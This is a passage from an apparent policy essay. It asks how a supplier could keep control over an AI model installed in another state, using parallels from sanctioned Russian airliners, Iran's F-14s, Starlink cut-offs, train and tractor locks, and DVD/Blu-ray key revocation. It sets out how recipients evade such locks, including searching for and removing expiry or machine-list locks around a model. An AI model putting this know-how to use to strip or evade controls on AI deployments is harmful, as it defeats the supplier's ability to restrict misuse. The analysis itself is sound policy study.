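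Replacing the jets has gone much worse than repairing them. Russian factories were supposed to build 127 airliners between 2023 and 2025 but delivered 13, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Restores Old Planes to Address Growing Airline Fleet Shortages* (2026). The state conglomerate Rostec has been bringing 12 Soviet- and Russian-made aircraft out of storage, some reportedly 30 years old. In October 2026 Moscow asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). The jets would be Airbuses or Boeings, so Vietnamese airlines that agreed would risk American sanctions.

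### The Russian fleet in 2025 and 2026

Russian airlines had 1,135 aircraft in October 2025, 1,088 of them in operation, according to Rosaviatsia figures that The Moscow Times also gives. About 760 of the aircraft, or 67%, were foreign-made. Reuters' *Russia asks UN aviation agency ICAO to ease sanctions over safety concerns* (2025) reported more than 700 jets, mostly Airbus and Boeing.

In June 2026 the newspaper Kommersant counted 130 of the 673 aircraft at the 11 largest airlines as not flying, or 19.3%, according to Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026). About 10% is normal in summer, so roughly 60 more jets than usual were idle. Eight months earlier, Rosaviatsia had counted only 4% of the national fleet as out of operation. The agency probably counts a jet waiting for an engine as part of the working fleet.

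The share of aircraft on the ground varied widely around the national average. The Aeroflot group had grounded 37 of its 349 aircraft, about the normal rate, while the other ten or so carriers had grounded 93 of 322. CargoForwarder reports that Nordwind was missing 12 of its 27 aircraft, including three of its four Boeing 777s. Azur Air, which had helped AerCap get a jet to Egypt, could fly only six of its 23 aircraft after Rosaviatsia inspected their engines.

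Pobeda, Aeroflot's budget airline, had all 42 of its Boeing 737s flying that summer. The BIS list includes 40 Pobeda aircraft, so servicing almost any plane in the fleet, anywhere in the world, required an American licence. Pobeda flies one common model, which many mechanics know how to service and for which used parts are plentiful. State ownership probably helped as well.

Newer aircraft have been harder to keep flying. S7, Russia's largest private carrier, had 31 of its 39 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets grounded in January 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Half of Russia's Airbus A320neo Fleet Grounded Amid Engine Problems, Sanctions* (2025). Their Pratt & Whitney engines need periodic inspections and overhauls that S7 can get only abroad. The sanctions have therefore most affected products so new that only the maker and a few partners could service them.

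Forecasts that Russia's civil fleet would collapse have been wrong several times. In early 2025 an aviation safety expert said that year might be the last for most of its foreign-made aircraft. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign intelligence service expected the fleet to shrink by more than half by 2026. Four months later the same service reported that Russia was keeping more than 700 Western aircraft airworthy, though fewer than 60 of its 93 foreign wide-body jets could fly. Kommersant's experts called the number of groundings "not a bad result" after nearly five years of sanctions. Aeroflot now plans to keep its narrow-body Boeings and Airbuses until 2030–35, according to ch-aviation's *Aeroflot to retain Boeing, Airbus narrowbodies until 2030-35*.

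The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe counted more than 800 equipment failures that cancelled a flight or forced an emergency landing between January and late November 2025, up from just over 200 in the same months of 2024 (The Moscow Times, *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025*, 2025). The German safety company JACDEC also found more technical incidents since 2022, but no clear rise in destroyed aircraft (Benson, *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as it Seems?*, 2025). JACDEC's head thought that more open reporting explained part of the increase in incidents.

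According to the Russian state news agency TASS, the Interstate Aviation Committee, which covers Russia and several of its neighbours, recorded 31 accidents in 2025, down from 46 in 2024, but deaths rose from 65 to 77. Most of the 2025 deaths came from the July crash of an Antonov built in 1976. So Western-built jets seem to be breaking down more often without crashing more often. So far, the shortage of parts has mainly cost Russian airlines money and led to cancelled flights and idle aircraft.

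### Iran's F-14s

Iran has flown American aircraft without American help for much longer. Under the Shah it ordered 80 F-14 fighters, then among the most advanced in the world, and it had received 79 by the 1979 revolution. The United States soon stopped all support. The F-14 looked like a good candidate for slow revocation because it was complicated and needed constant maintenance, and the US Navy was its only other operator.

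Iran nevertheless flew its F-14s throughout the war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988. Mechanics stripped some aircraft to repair others, and Iran learned to make some parts and bought others on the black market. Western and Iranian accounts disagree widely about how many F-14s could fly at any one time. In February 1985, six years after the revolution, Iran flew about 25 of them over Tehran in formation.

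Iranian buyers obtained F-14 parts from the US military's surplus sales. The Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon stopped selling the leftover parts in 2007, and Congress banned such sales in 2008. By then Iran had been running the aircraft for almost 30 years. Military yearbooks still listed about 40 Iranian F-14s in the early 2020s, though far fewer were probably fit to fly. In June 2025 Israel said it had bombed several on the ground.

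The American embargo weakened Iran's F-14 fleet and made it expensive to run. The aircraft spent much of their time in hangars, and they became less useful against the newest fighters every year. But Iran used them mostly against Iraq, which had nothing better, and Washington never had a date by which the fleet would be gone.

### How fast a fleet shrinks

A simple formula makes these cases comparable. If a fleet starts with N0 machines and loses a fixed share a of those remaining each year, the number left after t years is

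N(t) = N0(1 − a)^t

Setting N(t) to half of N0 gives the fleet's halving time, ln(0.5)/ln(1 − a). This is about 13.5 years at a loss of 5% a year, 7.4 years at 9%, and 2.4 years at 25%. The formula assumes a constant loss rate and no replacements. In real fleets the rate varies, because each dismantled jet keeps others flying for a while, and losses can speed up once there are no more jets to spare.

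Russia had 544 Airbus and Boeing jets in operation before the invasion and 467 a year later, a drop of 14%, according to the data company Cirium. Repossession seems to explain nearly all of this drop, and lack of parts very little. The drop of 77 aircraft almost matches Savelyev's figures of 75 and 78 for those lost abroad, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same jets. The first-year rate, at which the fleet would halve in four and a half years, therefore needs to be treated separately.

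Over a longer period the losses look slower. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) gives 817 foreign-made passenger aircraft in April 2022, after most of the repossessions. Rosaviatsia's figures imply about 760 in October 2025, a loss of 2% a year. Counting the 60 or so extra groundings of summer 2026 as permanent losses would raise this to about 4%. Interfax's *Federal Air Transport Agency expects over 300 airplanes, 200 helicopters to retire* (2025) reports Rosaviatsia's pessimistic forecast that 109 foreign aircraft will retire by 2030, which is about 3% a year. The worst figure is in a Ukrainian report from early 2025, Odessa Journal's *Over the course of a year, Russian airlines have lost nearly 60*. That total covers aircraft of all makes and would be about 5% of the fleet.

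The best-known measurement of AI chip failures comes from Meta's 2024 paper on training its Llama 3 models. Over 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, Meta attributed 148 unexpected interruptions to faulty chips and 72 to faulty chip memory. That is 1.3% of the chips in under two months, or about 9% a year. The rate of permanent loss is probably lower, since a restart or repair can bring some faulty chips back. Meta was also running its chips close to their limits day and night, and a ministry using them to answer staff questions would work them less hard.

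| Fleet | Yearly loss | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's F-14s, 1979 to the early 2020s, including those unfit to fly | 1.6% | 43 years |
| Russia's foreign-made aircraft, April 2022 to October 2025 | 2% | 34 years |
| The same fleet, counting extra groundings in 2026 as losses | 4% | 17 years |
| All Russian airliners, in the worst reported year | 5% | 13.5 years |
| AI chips, at the rate of faults in Meta's training run | 9% | 7.4 years |

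### Which parts of an AI system wear out

Refusing to supply anything further has no effect on a model's weights, which do not wear out. The chips do fail, and probably faster than airliners. Of 10,000 chips losing 9% a year, about 6,200 would still work after five years. A recipient that expects a cut-off can prepare by buying more than it needs. To have 10,000 working chips after five years, it would have to start with about 16,000. It could also do what the airlines did, and move good components out of dead servers or buy replacements through a broker in a third country. (Chips that stop without a fresh licence would be a different matter, because their maker could choose the date.)

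The recipient falls behind its rivals much faster than its chips fail. If the rest of the world doubled its computing power every year, after five years the recipient's surviving chips would give it only about a fiftieth of its original share of the world's total. That would badly hurt a state that wanted to train leading models of its own, but would hardly affect one that only wanted to go on running the model it had kept, as long as enough chips still worked.

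Software needs fixes, just as hardware does. Chips depend on their maker's drivers and firmware, and the model runs inside other programs that handle requests and store data. All of this software keeps working after the updates stop, but people keep finding security holes in it. A published fix can also show attackers where the hole is, which puts anyone who cannot install it in more danger. Some of the software is open source, so the recipient could still download those fixes, but it would have more trouble with the maker's own firmware and with the model itself. Users find new ways to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, and the supplier normally responds by retraining the model. A recipient with a readable copy and people with the skill could try to do this alone.

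Withholding security fixes can also harm the supplier. Its weights are still on servers in the recipient state, and if those servers are poorly protected, a third country's spies could steal them. The recipient could also object on humanitarian grounds. Russia asked the UN's aviation agency to ease the sanctions on the grounds that they endangered passengers, and a state whose hospitals ran on an unpatched model could similarly argue that patients were at risk.

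A recipient that gets no new versions also has a model with no information about events after its training. For many purposes, the recipient can fix this by including recent documents in the model's input. It is harder to make up for the model being less capable than newer ones, although the recipient can switch to an open-weight model once a better one appears.

Losing access to new versions matters more when the user has an opponent. A team defending a government network needs to find weaknesses before attackers do, and the attackers may have this year's model. A bank checking for fraud has the same problem, as does an army planning against an enemy with better software. The loss could do these users real damage within a year or two, perhaps sooner.

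Much government work has no opponent of this kind, so an old model is enough for translating letters, transcribing speech or sorting tax forms. It is also enough for some of the uses a supplier would most want to stop. A security service that searches recorded phone calls for signs of dissent needs only a model that understands ordinary speech, and most of the people it targets have no AI to help them avoid detection. Withholding updates from the service would do little to protect them.

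## Remote locks on machines: tractors, trains and satellite terminals

A remote lock lets a supplier choose when a machine stops working, which withholding parts does not. The supplier sends a command over a network, and the machine will not start, wherever it is and whoever has it. Many tractors and cars come with the equipment for this, partly because it deters thieves. In spring 2022, while lessors were still looking for their jets, a remote lock reportedly stopped farm machines that Russian soldiers had stolen.

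### The harvesters from Melitopol

Russian forces had held the southern Ukrainian city of Melitopol since early March when, over several weeks, soldiers emptied its John Deere dealership, Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN on 1 May 2022 in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. The soldiers first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, and eventually took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. Some went only to a nearby village, but others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia, where GPS last located them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. When the thieves tried to use the harvesters, they could not turn them on because someone had locked them remotely.

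That account comes almost entirely from one local businessman, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons. The theft is better documented than the lock. The dealer, Agrotek-Invest, posted about the thefts on Facebook, and Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* describes a video of tractors and combines on flatbed trailers. The other evidence for the lock comes from Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose equipment was also stolen. According to the German broadcaster DW, the company commented under the dealer's posts that a remote lock had stopped the machines from working.

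Nobody has established who sent the command. The Washington Times (2022) and the trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) both credited the dealership, but they were retelling CNN's report, which does not identify the sender. CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, but there is no reliable account of whether they succeeded. The dealer had lost the harvesters either way, and the contact pointed out that the thieves could still sell them for parts if the consultants failed.

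### How a lock command stops an engine

A modern harvester carries a modem with a SIM card, much like a phone's, and a satellite-navigation receiver. It also has several small computers, called controllers, that run the engine, the gearbox and the driver's screen. In normal use the modem reports the machine's position and any faults to the manufacturer. A lock uses the same link in the other direction. The details differ between makers, but the usual steps are these:

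1. Someone with the right authority marks the machine as stolen in the supplier's system.
2. The supplier's server sends a command with a cryptographic signature, a kind of seal that only the supplier can produce.
3. A computer in the machine checks the signature, so that a prankster or a rival cannot lock other people's tractors.
4. The machine stores the command in memory that survives a loss of power, and the engine controller refuses the next start.

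Once a machine has stored the order to stay locked, a thief gains nothing by cutting it off from the network. If the machine goes offline before the order arrives and never reconnects, it never receives the order, and most machines are built to keep running in that case. The harvesters in Chechnya must have been reachable for at least part of their journey, since their owners could track them there.

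A manufacturer could instead make a machine stop unless it receives a message from the supplier every few days. Thieves could then no longer keep a stolen machine running by keeping it offline. But few people would buy such a machine, because it could stop in the middle of the harvest in a valley with no phone signal, and every customer's machine could stop at the same time if the supplier's servers failed.

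Another option is a rule that the machine applies by itself. DW mentions that the Melitopol machines had geofencing, a virtual boundary around the area where they were supposed to be. If a machine has its own navigation receiver, its maker can program it to lock when it crosses such a boundary, without any message from outside.

In all these designs, the machine contains both the controller that enforces the lock and the software that triggers it, so whoever has the machine can take both apart at leisure.

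### Breaking the maker's lock: Deere and Newag

Farmers had been trying to get round Deere's software for years before the war because it restricted repairs. Deere's licence bars owners and independent mechanics from modifying the software on its machines, which can leave a farmer waiting for an authorised technician. DW reports that some American farmers have used pirated Ukrainian versions of the software to do their own repairs. The consultants in Russia therefore probably had earlier work to build on.

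In August 2022, three months after the Melitopol report, an Australian security researcher who uses the name Sick Codes demonstrated at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, that he had complete control of a Deere tractor display, the touchscreen computer that the driver uses. He played a farm-themed version of the video game Doom on it. The work took him months and required physical access to the hardware. It showed that one outsider with time and a few second-hand parts could defeat the protection on one of the machine's main computers. It did not show that anyone could start a locked harvester, because the display is not the engine controller.

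In a Polish case, engineers got locked machines moving again. In 2022 an independent workshop called SPS won a contract to overhaul trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag for a regional railway in Lower Silesia. SPS followed the manual and every system appeared to work, but the trains would not move. Newag blamed the overhaul. With the railway running short of trains, SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking team, to look at the software.

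Within a few months the three, Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz, had trains running again and had worked out why they had stopped. They described their findings at conferences in December 2023. The control software disabled a train and displayed a misleading fault under certain conditions, such as when the train had stood still for too long or a certain date had passed. One version of the software contained the coordinates of rival companies' workshops. Some trains also had a modem that reported the state of the lock, and the researchers thought it might have been able to lock a train remotely.

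Newag denied putting any such locks in its trains and suggested that hackers had tampered with the software. It sued SPS and the three researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. Polish prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into the locks. The researchers later said that one operator had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock one train, and that the job took ten minutes.

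Most of the Newag locks needed no network because they relied only on the train's own clock and navigation receiver. Staying offline, the simplest defence against a lock command, therefore did not work against them. The locks were also hidden, so the workshop spent a long time looking for a mechanical fault. Even so, three people with a train to experiment on defeated them, and what they learned helped them with other trains that ran similar software. Security engineers call a bypass that works on every device of the same design a class break. This risk grows as a supplier sells more machines, because a recipient can sacrifice one to learn how to unlock the rest.

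Court cases can deter a workshop in Poland from doing such work, but a recipient state could hire the engineers itself and make their work legal, as Russia did with its aircraft repairs.

Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya, has also complained of a remote lock. In August 2024 he published a video of himself driving a Tesla Cybertruck with a machine gun mounted on it and said that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, had given it to him. Musk denied it. A month later Kadyrov said that Musk had switched the truck off remotely and that Kadyrov's men had to tow it away from the front. Nobody has confirmed the shutdown, and a heavy electric truck could also simply break down in a war zone.

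### Starlink terminals in Russian hands

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is a much better documented case. Users connect through a terminal, a flat dish that exchanges data with satellites overhead. SpaceX has never officially sold the service in Russia, but smuggled terminals began reaching Russian troops in occupied Ukraine in 2023. According to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026), the terminals came through Central Asia and the Persian Gulf, and officers far behind the front used them to watch live drone footage and direct individual soldiers.

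SpaceX could have switched off every terminal near the front at any time. But the Ukrainian army also depended on Starlink and had many more unregistered terminals there than the Russians did, because volunteers and soldiers had bought them privately. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said a cut-off near the front line would be "catastrophic" for Ukrainian drone operations. For about two years, Russian users were protected from a cut-off because their terminals were hard to tell apart from Ukrainian ones.

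That changed when Russia put the terminals on drones. In the autumn of 2025 it began fitting them to the Molniya, a cheap model made partly of plywood and foam. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that an operator could now use live video to steer a drone at a moving lorry far behind the front, and that Ukraine's jamming equipment had little effect on the link. By January 2026 Russian drones were hitting vehicles on a main supply road up to 100 kilometres from the fighting, and on 26 January one circled over Kyiv for hours.

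Ukraine and SpaceX responded within days, and by 31 January they had introduced a speed limit, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. A terminal that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour for two minutes rebooted and lost its connection. Russia's BM-35 drone reportedly flies at 150 to 200 kilometres an hour, so it would cover only about five to seven kilometres before losing its connection. Musk said on 1 February that the steps seemed to have worked, according to Reuters' *Musk says steps to stop Russia from using Starlink* (2026).

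The second measure was a list of approved terminals. From 2 February, Ukrainian rules allowed a terminal to work in Ukraine only if its identifying numbers were on the list. *Countering russian drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) sets out the registration procedure. Soldiers registered through a military system and businesses through a state website, while civilians had to go to a government service centre with an identity document. Anyone with several terminals had to bring them all. The Ukrainian government compiled the list, and SpaceX refused service to every terminal not on it (Khimich, *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, 2026).

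SpaceX stopped carrying data from the terminals in Russian hands on its network, so it did not have to alter them or send them a command. On 4 February Russian military bloggers reported that frontline troops had lost their connections, and the next day Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced that the Russian terminals no longer worked. The blackout came nine days after the flight over Kyiv.

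Many Ukrainians lost their connections too. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification* said that the first version of the list covered terminals whose owners had applied by midnight on 3 February, and that later applicants might have to wait up to 48 hours. Queues formed early in the morning at service centres running on emergency power. Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection* reported the fall in traffic, of about 75%, from the work of the network analyst Doug Madory. Russian troops can hardly have accounted for three-quarters of the country's Starlink traffic, so much of the drop probably came from Ukrainians who had not yet registered.

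### What the cut-off did to the Russian army

The loss soon affected Russian units. A Ukrainian brigade in the Zaporizhzhia region said the Russians opposite it were attacking less and flying fewer small attack drones. One person quoted in The Moscow Times (Kitachayev, 2026) said infantry units had ended up "in an information bubble", unable to tell what was happening on either side of them. In the last two weeks of February, Ukraine took more territory than it lost, for the first time since 2023.

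The US Defense Intelligence Agency and the American military command in Europe later reached a similar view, telling Congress that the Starlink cut-off had left Russian capabilities "temporarily yet significantly degraded", according to United24 Media's *Ukraine Recaptures 400 Sq Km of Territory* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report. But on 10 February, the same month as the cut-off, Russia's own censor began slowing down Telegram, the messaging app through which many units shared coordinates and drone footage. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) treats the two as a double blow, and nobody has worked out how much of the damage each one did.

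Kolomychenko expected the loss of Starlink to cause the Russian army "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems", because it still had radios and fibre-optic cables. The substitutes were slower and clumsier. A Ukrainian source told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that troops set up chains of modems and relay stations a couple of kilometres apart. *Moscow is in a hurry to replace Starlink with analogues* describes dishes 60 to 120 centimetres across that connect to Russia's older Yamal and Express satellites. The dishes can stand well behind the front, with Wi-Fi links carrying the signal forward.

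Russia relied more on mesh networks for its long-range drones. Each drone in a mesh passes the signal to the next until it reaches the operator. A mesh is hard to jam, but it requires many drones in the air at once, each with its own modem. In the south, Russian forces flew fewer small drones and dropped more glide bombs. A Ukrainian drone commander thought Russia would need about six months to find an alternative to Starlink. In May, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned that Russia might have its own satellite network along much of the front within a year.

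The quickest way back onto Starlink was to get a Russian terminal onto the Ukrainian list. Russian recruiters looked for Ukrainians who would register terminals in their own names. *Ukraine's SBU Unveils Agents Who Illegally Activated 76 Starlink Terminals* (Savić, 2026) reports that in July the SBU, Ukraine's security service, said it had found unemployed Kyiv residents who had activated 76 terminals for Russia after receiving offers on Telegram. A day later the SBU announced the arrest of a man in Dnipro whom it accused of activating more than 1,000 terminals, using other people's details at post offices (Dubovyk, 2026, *Dnipro Suspect Arrested Over 1,000 Smuggled Starlink Terminals*). The February cut-off had disabled some thousands of terminals, so the Dnipro scheme alone may have restored a substantial share of them.

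Khimich concludes from this that a service civilians can freely buy cannot reliably keep out a military user, so a government must either restrict civilian sales or accept some abuse. He is probably right that such a service cannot keep every enemy terminal off its network. But the authorities blocked all of the 1,000 terminals once they had found them. The fraud had given Russia no lasting control over any of them, whereas a tractor stays unlocked once its owner has replaced its software.

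### The same control over Ukraine's drones

In October the restrictions affected Ukraine, which had asked for them. Since the spring, Ukrainian drones with SpaceX connections had been hitting moving targets dozens and sometimes hundreds of kilometres behind the Russian front (Kuragina, *Tethered to Starlink*, 2026). They could fly fast because the Ukrainian military had special accounts, exempt from the speed limit, on Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments and armed forces.

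On the night of 14 October, the exempt terminals began to lose their connections in flight without warning. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that connections dropped at speeds from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the unit and the drone. The next day SpaceX's threshold rose to 160 kilometres an hour. Ukrainian media quoted military officials as saying that service had fully resumed that morning, but Militarnyi reported on 16 October that it still had not fully resumed.

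Reports conflict on who ordered the change. According to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026), Reuters' sources said the order came from the White House, while sources who spoke to Axios denied that the administration was involved. A Ukrainian drone specialist quoted by Militarnyi would not rule out a software fault. Ukrainian officers had missions disrupted or cancelled because of a setting they could neither see nor change, even though they had the terminals, a contract running to April 2027 and a cooperative supplier.

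### Needing a network to work, or only to be locked

A harvester can cut wheat offline. It needs a network connection only to receive the order to stop, so its user loses little by disconnecting it. A Starlink terminal is useless offline, so its user cannot hide it from SpaceX and still use it.

| Machine | Does it need the supplier's network to do its job? | What stops it | How a user gets round the lock |
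|---|---|---|---|
| Deere harvester | No | A command stored in the machine | Stay offline beforehand, or alter the software |
| Newag train | No | Conditions in the train's own software | Alter the software |
| Tesla Cybertruck (Kadyrov's claim) | No | A remote command, if the claim is true | Not known |
| Starlink terminal | Yes | SpaceX's network refuses its data | Register under a false name, or use another network |

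The difference also determines who has to do the work. To keep a harvester locked, the supplier needs software that will hold out for years against people who can open the machine whenever they like. Russian engineers could take a Starlink terminal apart just as easily, but SpaceX refuses it service from equipment they cannot reach. To get service, they have to keep deceiving SpaceX about who is using the terminal.

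A networked lock still removes only what the network provided. After 4 February the drones could fly and the guns could fire, and commanders went back to older ways of reaching their men. Cables replaced Starlink fairly well for a headquarters in a cellar, but the Russians had nothing that could replace it on a cheap drone chasing a lorry 80 kilometres away.

An AI model installed on a ministry's own servers is like the harvester, while one that the supplier hosts is closer to the terminal. If the ministry's system is air-gapped, the supplier can't send it a lock command. The supplier could build a lock into the software around the model, with an expiry date or a list of permitted machines, as the Newag software reportedly had. But the ministry's engineers could look for the lock and remove it on a test server without risking the copy in daily use. Their job would be easier than Dragon Sector's,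 who had to work on trains that a railway was waiting for.

Suppliers can also move part of a machine's job onto their own network. Deere sells a correction signal that lets a tractor steer itself to within a few centimetres. If Deere withdraws the signal, the tractor still runs, but the driver has to steer by hand or accept wider errors. An AI supplier could similarly install a modest model at the customer's site and send the hardest questions to a stronger one on its own servers. It could withdraw the stronger model at any time, leaving the customer with the modest one. But customers who fear a cut-off would notice the arrangement and have good reason to test how well they could manage on the local model alone.

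## Copy protection and revocable keys

Film studios have sold encrypted files to customers they do not trust since 1997, when DVDs went on sale in the United States. Digital rights management (DRM) restricts what a buyer can do with a file after receiving it. An AI supplier that encrypted a model before installing it on a ministry's servers would be in much the same position as the studios. The industry's first scheme failed within three years, and its successor included a way to revoke players that customers already owned.

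### Why the customer has the key

Encryption normally protects a message from outsiders, who lack the key that the sender and recipient have. In DRM, the sender also wants to guard against the recipient. A player has to decrypt a film before anyone can watch it, so the key must be inside the player, which the customer has at home. Designers can hide the key, but the customer can take the player apart or, if it is a program on a PC, search the computer's memory while a film is running.

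DVDs used the Content Scramble System, whose keys went only to licensed manufacturers. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed player and found the decryption method and keys. They wrote a program called DeCSS that could decrypt DVDs, and within months hundreds of websites offered it. The studios could have left the compromised player's key off new discs, but the system's keys were so short that other programmers soon calculated many of the rest.

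DeCSS was a class break because one discovery defeated the protection on every DVD. Schneier (2016) points out in *Class Breaks* that the attacker can then pass the method on to people without the skill to find it. The security of a lock on thousands of identical devices therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to break the first time. Rohlf (2024), who considers proposed licence checks on AI chips closely related to DRM, argues that each additional chip must be hard to unlock.

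### The HDCP master key

HDCP, a standard created by Intel, suffered a more complete class break. It encrypts the signal on the cable between a player and a television and checks that both devices have a licence. In *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, a post for Princeton's technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten explained that the whole system depended on one secret table, the master key.

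The table, M, has 40 rows and 40 columns of 56-bit numbers. Each device has a public number of 40 binary digits, exactly 20 of them ones. To make a player's private key, the licensing authority takes the 20 rows that match the ones in its public number and adds them together, column by column. For a television it adds columns instead of rows. When someone connects the two, they exchange public numbers, and each adds up the 20 entries of its own private key that match the ones in the other's number. Both get the same total:

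K = sum of M(i, j) over all i in A and all j in B, modulo 2^56

A is the set of positions of the 1s in the player's number, and B is the same for the television's. An eavesdropper who sees the public numbers cannot calculate K without the table or one of the private keys.

The scheme is weak because all of this is addition. Each private key gives an attacker 40 simple equations about the table, so an attacker with the keys of about 40 devices can solve for the whole table, as long as the devices' public numbers differ in the right way. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues pointed this out in 2001 in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*.

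In September 2010 someone anonymously posted the HDCP master key table online. Intel tested it and found that it worked. *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key for Blu-ray Is Real* (Mastis, 2010) reported that Intel believed somebody had calculated the table, although news reports called it a leak. The description of *The master key* (2024), a talk at the German hackers' congress 38C3, supports Intel's view, since the speaker's group had derived the table using public sources and "cheapish hardware".

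Anyone with the table can make valid keys for devices that no manufacturer ever built. Blocking one of those keys achieves nothing, because a pirate can make another. *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012) describes the table's publication as effectively killing the first version of HDCP, which a redesigned second version was by then replacing. A supplier that derives every customer's key from one secret therefore loses its power to revoke any of them if that secret leaks.

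### How a disc can exclude a player

The designers of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), the protection on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, expected some players' keys to leak. Eight companies, including IBM, Sony and Disney, developed it, and a body called AACS LA issues the keys. According to AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2012), each player gets a set of secret device keys in the factory, and each disc carries a Media Key Block. Playing a film takes three steps:

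1. The player uses its device keys to decrypt one entry in the block, which gives it the media key.
2. It combines the media key with an identifier on the disc and uses the result to decrypt the title key, which belongs to that film.
3. It decrypts the film with the title key.

If a player's keys leak, AACS LA changes the block on later discs so that those keys no longer produce the media key. The player needs no internet connection and no stored list of revoked keys, because each new disc carries the current exclusions.

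This is hard to do for a billion players without filling the disc with keys. AACS uses the subset-difference method, which Dalit Naor, Moni Naor and Jeff Lotspiech presented in 2001 and described in full in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2002). The method places the devices at the bottom of a tree in which every branch splits in two. The authority then sorts the devices that should keep working into groups. Each group contains all the devices under one branch except those under a smaller branch within it.

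Suppose there are eight devices and the authority wants to exclude numbers 3 and 6. Devices 1 to 4 are on one main branch and 5 to 8 are on the other, so the authority can cover the remaining devices with only two groups, 1 to 4 without 3 and 5 to 8 without 6. Each group has its own key. The authority encrypts the media key once for each group and puts the two ciphertexts on the disc. Devices 3 and 6 can't decrypt either one, even if their owners pool their keys.

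To exclude r devices, the authority needs at most 2r − 1 ciphertexts, one per group. It starts with a list of the r devices and repeatedly replaces two neighbouring items with the branch where they meet. Each replacement adds at most two groups and shortens the list by one. After r − 1 replacements there are at most 2r − 2 groups, and covering the rest of the tree adds at most one more.

Each device belongs to an enormous number of possible groups, so it cannot store a key for every one. It calculates them from secret labels instead. A one-way function turns a branch's label into labels for the two smaller branches below it, plus a key, so anyone with a label can work down the tree but not up. For each branch above it, a device gets the labels of the side branches that split off from its own path. These let it calculate the key of every group it belongs to, and of none that excludes it. With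 N devices, the number of keys each must store, counting these labels as keys, is

½(log N)² + ½ log N + 1

where the logarithms are to base 2. For about a billion devices, N = 2^30, this comes to 450 + 15 + 1 = 466. To exclude 1,000 of them, the disc needs at most 1,999 ciphertexts. The table compares this with giving every device a single key of its own, and with the simpler of the two methods in the paper, which uses only whole branches as groups.

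| Method | Keys in each device | Ciphertexts to exclude 1,000 of 2^30 devices |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each device | 1 | about 1.07 billion |
| Whole branches | 31 | at most about 20,000 |
| Subset difference | 466 | at most 1,999 |

AACS keys are 16 bytes long, so 466 of them take up about 7.5 kilobytes, and 1,999 ciphertexts take up about 32 kilobytes plus a little indexing. Either amount is negligible on a disc that can hold 25 gigabytes. If a manufacturer's players are all on one branch of the key tree, the authority can exclude them together using no more space than it would need to exclude a single device. Naor and colleagues also showed how to identify whose keys a pirate's decoder contains by giving it specially prepared messages and checking which ones it can decrypt.

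### The AACS leaks of 2007

Attackers took keys from the players instead of breaking the encryption. In December 2006, eight months after the first HD DVD films went on sale, they began reading title keys from the memory of PCs running licensed player software. On 11 February 2007, a Doom9 forum member called Arnezami extracted a processing key, the AACS term for the key of one of the groups in the tree. Princeton CITP reported that week that, according to Arnezami, the key could decrypt every existing HD DVD and Blu-ray disc. All the discs had used the same few group keys because AACS LA had not yet excluded anyone. By the end of the month, attackers also had device keys from WinDVD, a popular PC player.

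AACS LA could have excluded WinDVD at once, but that would have stopped paying users from playing new discs, so it worked with manufacturers instead. On 6 April WinDVD's publisher, Corel, issued an update with new keys, and AACS LA announced that it had expired the old ones. *HD DVD, Blu-ray protection in question after attacks* described this as the industry's first use of the revocation feature and gave 23 April as the expected start date for the new discs. They took about a month longer, partly because the licence required AACS LA to give player manufacturers 90 days' notice before blacklisting their keys.

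Shops were due to start selling the new discs on 22 May. Customers who got them a few days early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked. But on 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, released an update that could copy the new discs. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) concluded that SlySoft had extracted another player's key earlier and kept it secret until AACS LA had blacklisted the others. On 23 May another processing key appeared on the web, and AACS LA did not revoke it until 7 September.

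If attackers take *a* days to extract a key after each change, and the authority takes *c* days to respond with new discs, new releases stay protected for *a*/(*a* + *c*) of the time. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* guessed that attackers would need about three weeks. If the authority takes 90 days to respond, new releases are protected for 21/111 of the time, or about 19%. An attacker who keeps a spare key, as SlySoft did, reduces this to zero. Even a film released during the protected period becomes readable when the next key leaks, because a working player must play old discs as well as new ones.

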